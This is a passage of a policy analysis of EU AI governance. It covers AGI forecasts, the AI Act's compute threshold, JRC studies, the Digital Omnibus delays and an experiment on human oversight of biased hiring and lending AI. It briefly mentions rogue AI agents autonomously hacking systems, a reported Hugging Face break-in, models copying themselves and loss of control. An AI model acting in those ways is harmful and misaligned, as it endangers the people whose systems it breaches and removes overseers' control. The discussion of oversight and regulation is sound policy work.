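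Mehnert and colleagues found that European organisations are adopting AI unevenly. Fragmented markets, limited data access, skills shortages and investment gaps hold them back. The researchers identified three strategic priorities: acting under uncertainty, using wider adoption to strengthen competitiveness, and shaping a distinct European path for AI. They concluded that Europe's future in AI depends on technological breakthroughs, coordinated policy and broad adoption.

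The scenarios in *The futures of artificial intelligence* treat the future course of AI as an open question, which the 2025 report did not do. The priority of acting under uncertainty is also sensible, because research programmes run for years and officials cannot wait until the course of the technology is clear. But wider adoption and a distinct European path can conflict in the short term, because the quickest way for a company to adopt AI is often to buy the best available model, which will usually be American. The priorities also concern research and innovation, so they cannot replace an assessment of what advanced AI could mean for security or democratic control.

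### How soon advanced AI might arrive

The 2025 report covers the period to 2040 but does not estimate when AI might reach any particular level. In December 2025, the research institute RAND Europe and CFG published a report on Europe's preparedness for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks. They estimated that AGI would arrive between 2030 and 2040. On that estimate, it would arrive within the Commission's planning period, and the EU would have at least four years to prepare.

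The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects faster progress. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026, its forecasters estimated a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. They also thought AI that could replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless there was a substantial deliberate slowdown. Beating top experts is a higher standard than matching people at most tasks, so the gap between the two forecasts is, if anything, larger than the difference in their dates.

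The AI Futures Project, which had sharply shortened its forecasts since its previous update, relies mainly on an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one company. The Commission would be unwise to plan on that forecast alone, but equally unwise to make 2030 the earliest date in its scenarios, because some well-informed forecasters think a much earlier arrival is about as likely as not. More than ten months after the call for evidence closed, contributions written in January 2026 already predate a large change in expectations.

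By then the Commission had begun to treat some of these dangers as current events. The *Commission work programme 2027* (2026), published on 4 November, lists "rogue artificial intelligence agents autonomously hacking other systems" in its opening, alongside Russian attacks, surging energy prices and extreme drought. The wording fits the break-in at Hugging Face that July. The 2025 report had named malfunction and misalignment as risks to assess, but only in general terms. The incident gave the Commission a concrete example before its promised scenarios had appeared. For 2027 the Commission plans a blueprint for industrial AI in five sectors, including health, defence and space, and measures to strengthen Europe's position in chips, data and computing power.

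## How JRC work reached the AI Act and its implementation

Unlike the Commission's foresight reports, which set out aims, the AI Act places legal duties on companies and public bodies. The Commission proposed it in April 2021, the European Parliament and the Council signed it in June 2024, and it entered into force on 1 August 2024. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), the law regulates AI systems by their risks and general-purpose AI models by their capabilities. It bans a few practices, such as social scoring. It allows high-risk systems, such as those for choosing staff or assessing borrowers, if they meet requirements on data, documentation, accuracy and human oversight. Some other systems, including chatbots, carry duties to inform users, and most uses of AI face few new rules.

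A general-purpose AI model can competently perform a wide range of tasks. Its developer must document the model, publish a summary of the training data and have a policy for respecting copyright. If the model poses systemic risk, meaning a large-scale risk specific to the most capable models, the developer must also test it, reduce the dangers and report serious incidents. The Act presumes systemic risk when developers use more than 10^25 arithmetic operations to train a model. A common rule of thumb is:

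training compute ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

Parameters are the values a model adjusts as it learns, and tokens are words or pieces of words. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10^24 operations, just under the threshold. Training the same model on 20 trillion tokens would exceed it. A developer can argue that a model above the threshold does not pose a systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing one.

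The Joint Research Centre says on its AI Watch website that its scientific input helped make the AI Act possible. The public documents show some influence from its technical research on questions lawmakers had to settle, and very little from its foresight work.

### Defining AI

AI Watch, the Commission's monitoring service, had to define AI before it could measure anything. The Joint Research Centre's *AI WATCH. Defining Artificial Intelligence*, published in February 2020, therefore proposed a short taxonomy of research fields and a list of keywords. Analysts can use such a list to sort papers or companies, but it is much less useful to a company that wants to know whether a law covers its product.

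The officials who prepared the Act cited the JRC report in a footnote to the European Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2021) as an analysis of existing definitions. They also cited a forthcoming update covering 37 policy reports, 23 research publications and three market reports. Another footnote refers readers to a 2018 JRC report on AI for more about the technology's risks. But the definition they quoted in the main text came from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries.

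The proposal's legal definition of AI also resembled the OECD's. It covered software that, for objectives set by people, produces outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. An annex listed the qualifying techniques, including machine learning, logic-based methods and statistics. The Commission wanted the definition to be technology-neutral, according to *Artificial intelligence act*, a European Parliament briefing on the proposal, but including statistics risked covering a lot of ordinary software.

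By October 2021, the law was also influencing the JRC's research. *AI Watch. Defining Artificial Intelligence 2.0*, the update the JRC finished that month, included the Commission's new legal definition in its review but kept a separate working definition for monitoring.

Lawmakers later dropped the list of techniques. The final Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that operates with varying degrees of autonomy and infers from its inputs how to generate outputs. This closely follows the OECD's revised definition of 8 November 2023, which CR-online's *OECD updates definition of Artificial Intelligence* reported the EU was expected to adopt. The JRC helped officials survey the options, but the wording more likely came from the OECD.

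### Rules for general-purpose models

The JRC had a more direct role after the Act's adoption. Between September 2024 and June 2025 it coordinated a pool of outside experts who worked with the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. The Joint Research Centre (2025) published the experts' six studies in October 2025 and stated that the work had informed the Commission's July guidelines on who must comply with the rules. The claim is specific, but it is the JRC's own account of its influence.

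A comparison with the rules suggests that the Commission used the research selectively.

| Question | Approach in the JRC studies | Rule in force |
|---|---|---|
| When does someone who modifies a model take on a developer's duties? | Check how far the model's behaviour has changed | When the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute |
| Which models have "high-impact capabilities"? | Combine results from many benchmarks | Those above 10^25 operations, by presumption |
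| When does a model's reach matter? | Treat reach as a criterion for systemic risk | The Act presumes a high impact on the market at 10,000 registered business users in the EU |

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set out the one-third rule. A company can calculate its compute before release, while a behavioural test requires agreement on what to measure and how much change is enough. The compute rule is simpler and easier to enforce, but it can miss a modification that uses little compute and removes a model's safeguards.

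The study on high-impact capabilities in the Joint Research Centre's *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* offers a way to check whether compute is still a good proxy for capability. The researchers start with the scores of many models on a varied set of benchmarks. They then apply principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the weighted combinations of scores accounting for most of the differences between models. Regulators can then compare a new model with the most advanced ones using one or a few numbers instead of a long list of results. The method could identify a highly capable model that needed little training compute. However, it depends on good benchmarks, which lose their value when models have seen the questions in training or nearly all models score close to 100%.

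The Joint Research Centre's *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* proposes a "dual-trigger" framework, which considers a model's safety test results as well as its capability. Two models with equal knowledge of biology can pose different risks if one readily helps with a weapon and the other refuses. The researchers acknowledged that safety benchmarks were still developing.

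They took their examples of systemic risk from the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Developers who sign the voluntary Code can use it to show that they comply with the Act. The Code's safety chapter covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

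*General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025) includes the usual notice that it does not necessarily reflect the Commission's position. In *AI model developers see EU rules become clearer with scientific studies*, Bertuzzi (2025) wrote that the six reports "could shape enforcement". That is a reasonable expectation, since officials will need a method for disputing a company's claim about its model, and the JRC has supplied several.

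### Late standards and the Digital Omnibus

The Act's requirements for high-risk systems are general. For example, a system must be accurate enough for its purpose, but the Act does not specify how to measure accuracy in a tool that ranks job applicants. European standards bodies are supposed to provide these details in harmonised standards written at the Commission's request. A company that follows one of these standards is legally presumed to meet the corresponding requirement.

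JRC researchers have compared international AI standards with the Act since 2021. In a 2024 policy brief, they argued that the European standards should address risks to people's health, safety and rights, whereas existing risk management standards tend to focus on risks to an organisation's own objectives. The advice was useful, but the brief alone is not evidence that the standards committees followed it. Establishing the JRC's influence would require comparing its advice with the finished standards, but these have been delayed.

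The Commission asked for the standards by April 2025, more than a year before most high-risk rules were due to apply, but the standards bodies missed the deadline. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law amending the Act, attributes a heavier compliance burden than expected to late standards and late national arrangements for supervision and conformity assessment. Without standards, companies would have had to interpret the requirements themselves and might have had to redo the work when the standards came out.

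According to Leaseurope, a leasing industry federation, the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems will now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and those for systems embedded in products from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. The Commission had originally proposed that the rules start when standards became available, and no later than these dates. Parliament and the Council preferred fixed dates, which are easier to plan for but will cause the same problem again if the standards are still missing.

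Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argued that the changes were "more cosmetic than real" and that the EU had mainly given itself more time. She considers the Act's requirements for high-risk systems still too demanding. The Omnibus did make some substantive changes. Lawmakers narrowed the definition of a safety component, so fewer products will count as high-risk, and they softened the duty to ensure that staff understand AI. But Raposo is right that most of the demanding requirements remain. Stress-testing could also have exposed the risk of delay, because late standards are an obvious scenario to test for a law that relies on them.

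### Testing human oversight

Article 14 of the Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them and prevent or reduce harm, including to fundamental rights. An overseer must be able to understand the system's limits and override its output. The Act also warns of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine.

Researchers from the EU Policy Lab and elsewhere in the JRC tested whether this kind of oversight prevents discrimination. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues first recruited 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany to play job and loan applicants. They added up numbers for five minutes, which measured how productive they would be as employees. They also received a loan that tripled in value and decided how much to pay back.

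The researchers used the results to train two kinds of AI system. The "generic" kind used gender and nationality, and strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The "fair" kind ignored both, which lowered its accuracy in the lending task from about 92% to 85%, though the researchers did not check either figure on separate data.

In the summer of 2023, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in the two countries chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. The researchers assigned 460 of them to decide alone, 474 to receive advice from the fair AI and 477 to receive it from the generic AI. Participants with AI advice saw how the system graded each characteristic. Those with the generic AI also read a warning that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. All participants earned more if the applicants they chose performed well or repaid more.

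Participants who decided alone favoured women and Germans. With the fair AI, the preference for women disappeared, but the nationality bias remained. With the generic AI, participants discriminated against women and Italians. Participants were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the discriminatory one.

The professionals did not follow either system closely. Even when the AI graded one applicant two points above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, although most would have earned significantly more by always accepting the advice. Gaudeul and colleagues concluded that the professionals showed algorithm aversion, a reluctance to accept a machine's advice, rather than automation bias. But the discriminatory advice did shift their choices, so an overseer who generally distrusts a system can still pass on some of its bias.

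The participants' own preferences had about as much influence with AI advice as without it. This is evidence against the fear that people would use a fair system to discriminate more precisely. In follow-up interviews and workshops with 13 participants, they said they would put their company's interests before their own view of fairness, and asked for better guidance on when to override a recommendation.

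The experiment has limits. Participants earned only about €4 to €6 on average, and those who resisted the discriminatory AI generally gave up some of that money. A real employer might also profit from following a biased system, but would face legal and reputational risks that the experiment left out. Participants also questioned how the researchers had chosen and graded the applicants' characteristics.

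Even so, the results strongly suggest that a warning and an override button are not enough. An employer would also need to check the final decisions for differences between groups, including decisions where the overseer rejected the AI's advice. Gaudeul and colleagues recommended such monitoring on a regular basis, along with training and clear rules on when to override.

Deciding what counts as a correct override is harder. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out that overseers who protect job applicants' rights must apply EU non-discrimination law, which depends heavily on context, and cannot simply adopt the developer's statistical measure of fairness. Without an agreed right answer, it is difficult to show that the AI unduly influenced someone.

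Better explanations may help people make fairer decisions with AI. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), non-experts made simulated parole decisions with and without AI advice. Their AI-assisted decisions were fairer when they also saw a visual explanation of the system's overall bias. The professionals in the JRC experiment had also seen the AI's preferences, so how developers present such information may matter as much as whether they provide it.

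The oversight duty was already in the 2021 proposal, so the experiment cannot have inspired it. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) states that the research aims to inform future standards and guidelines. This is not yet evidence of influence, but the postponement gives the people writing those documents more time to use the results.

### Foresight and the order of events

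The dates rule out much of the influence that foresight could have had. The EU Policy Lab presented *Risks on the Horizon* in July 2024, a month after lawmakers signed the Act and seven months after they reached political agreement on it. The 2025 Strategic Foresight Report, which praised the Code of Practice, came out in September 2025, two months after the Code.

The 2024 AI Act also mentioned misalignment before the Commission's foresight report, which did so more than a year later and in less detail. The Act's recitals, which explain its purpose, refer to problems of control "relating to alignment with human intent" and to models that copy themselves or train other models.

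Foresight was not a prominent part of the Commission's case for the 2021 proposal, although earlier foresight could still have influenced it, and officials may have used scenarios informally or in supporting analysis. In the introduction to its impact assessment, the Commission described two years of preparation. It had consulted a group of 52 experts, received more than 500 submissions on ethics guidelines, tested a checklist with over 350 organisations and heard from more than 1,250 stakeholders on a policy paper. The introduction names no foresight exercise, and none of the chapter headings refers to one. The section "How will the problem evolve?" takes up less than a page. The introduction does include forecasts, such as a consultancy's estimate that AI could add about 1.2 percentage points a year to global growth, but these concern the size of the market.

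The proposal had no chapter on general-purpose models. The Commission had based its risk tiers on what people use a system for, which works for a tool that screens job applications but not for a model that can write a poem, a contract or a computer virus. The Council and Parliament added a chapter during the negotiations, which were under way when ChatGPT appeared. An earlier sign came in 2020, when OpenAI released GPT-3, a language model that could do many tasks without special training. A scenario in which a few such models became the basis for thousands of products would have exposed the gap. But foresight entered the Commission's guidelines for preparing laws only later in 2021, and few governments were planning for such models at the time.

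### Room for later foresight

The Commission can change parts of the Act without proposing a new law. Under the 2024 text, it can add uses to the high-risk list if they fall within the existing areas, such as education or employment, and pose at least as much risk as those already listed. It can also remove uses from the list, revise the compute threshold as algorithms and hardware improve, and add benchmarks for judging capability. Parliament or the Council can block such changes. The Commission must consider each year whether to change the high-risk list or the bans, and the 2024 text schedules broader reviews for 2028 and 2029, then every four years.

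The Omnibus left the rules for general-purpose AI in force, including the compute threshold. Lawmakers also gave the Commission the power to limit some requirements for products where other EU laws protect people equally well.

Foresight could help the Commission decide in advance when to use these powers. If developers learned to get the same performance from a tenth of the compute, a model trained with 10^24 operations would match one that now needs 10^25, but it would not be presumed to pose systemic risk. The Act does not require officials to work through such scenarios, but the Commission could prepare for this one by choosing benchmark results that would trigger a review of the threshold. The JRC's capability study offers a method for doing so.

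The Commission can propose new bans after its annual review, but only Parliament and the Council can adopt them. In the Omnibus, they banned AI systems for making child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent, from 2 December 2026. They cited the Act's review clause and the "widespread use" of such systems. The bans are well justified, but they came after the technology had hurt many people.

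### Competing advice in November 2026

The Commission has received two new sets of recommendations that differ on what it should do next. On 16 November 2026, the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies and the Group of Chief Scientific Advisors, both independent advisers to the Commission, issued a joint statement. In the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence*, they argued that traditional safeguards are no longer enough and that the EU should enforce the AI Act without weakening existing law. They would let low-risk applications advance faster but require stronger testing and human oversight for systems that are highly autonomous or difficult to reverse.

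Two weeks later Jim Hagemann Snabe, the EU's special envoy for industrial AI, presented a blueprint to Commission President Ursula von der Leyen. He had planned to deliver it in March but brought it forward because AI was advancing quickly, according to EUbusiness' *Europe must seize opportunity of AI to drive growth* (2026). He proposed ten initiatives, including one to raise Europe's share of the world's computing capacity to 15%, and called for simpler rules, more data sharing, certification of AI models and targeted financing. He gave Europe 12 to 18 months to catch up with the US and China, according to Euronews' *Europe has 12-18 months to catch up with US and China* (2026).

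The advisers and the envoy both want AI to preserve human agency and Europe to depend less on foreign technology. They disagree most clearly about speed. Simplification is compatible with the advisers' position if it removes duplicate paperwork, but not if it removes tests of dangerous systems. The advisers also want Europe to be able to evaluate models independently of the companies that make them, and a fast certificate would be worth little without that ability. Independent evaluation would require skilled evaluators, computing power and access to the models. Europe would have to secure these within the envoy's 12 to 18 months for certification to keep up with the adoption he wants.
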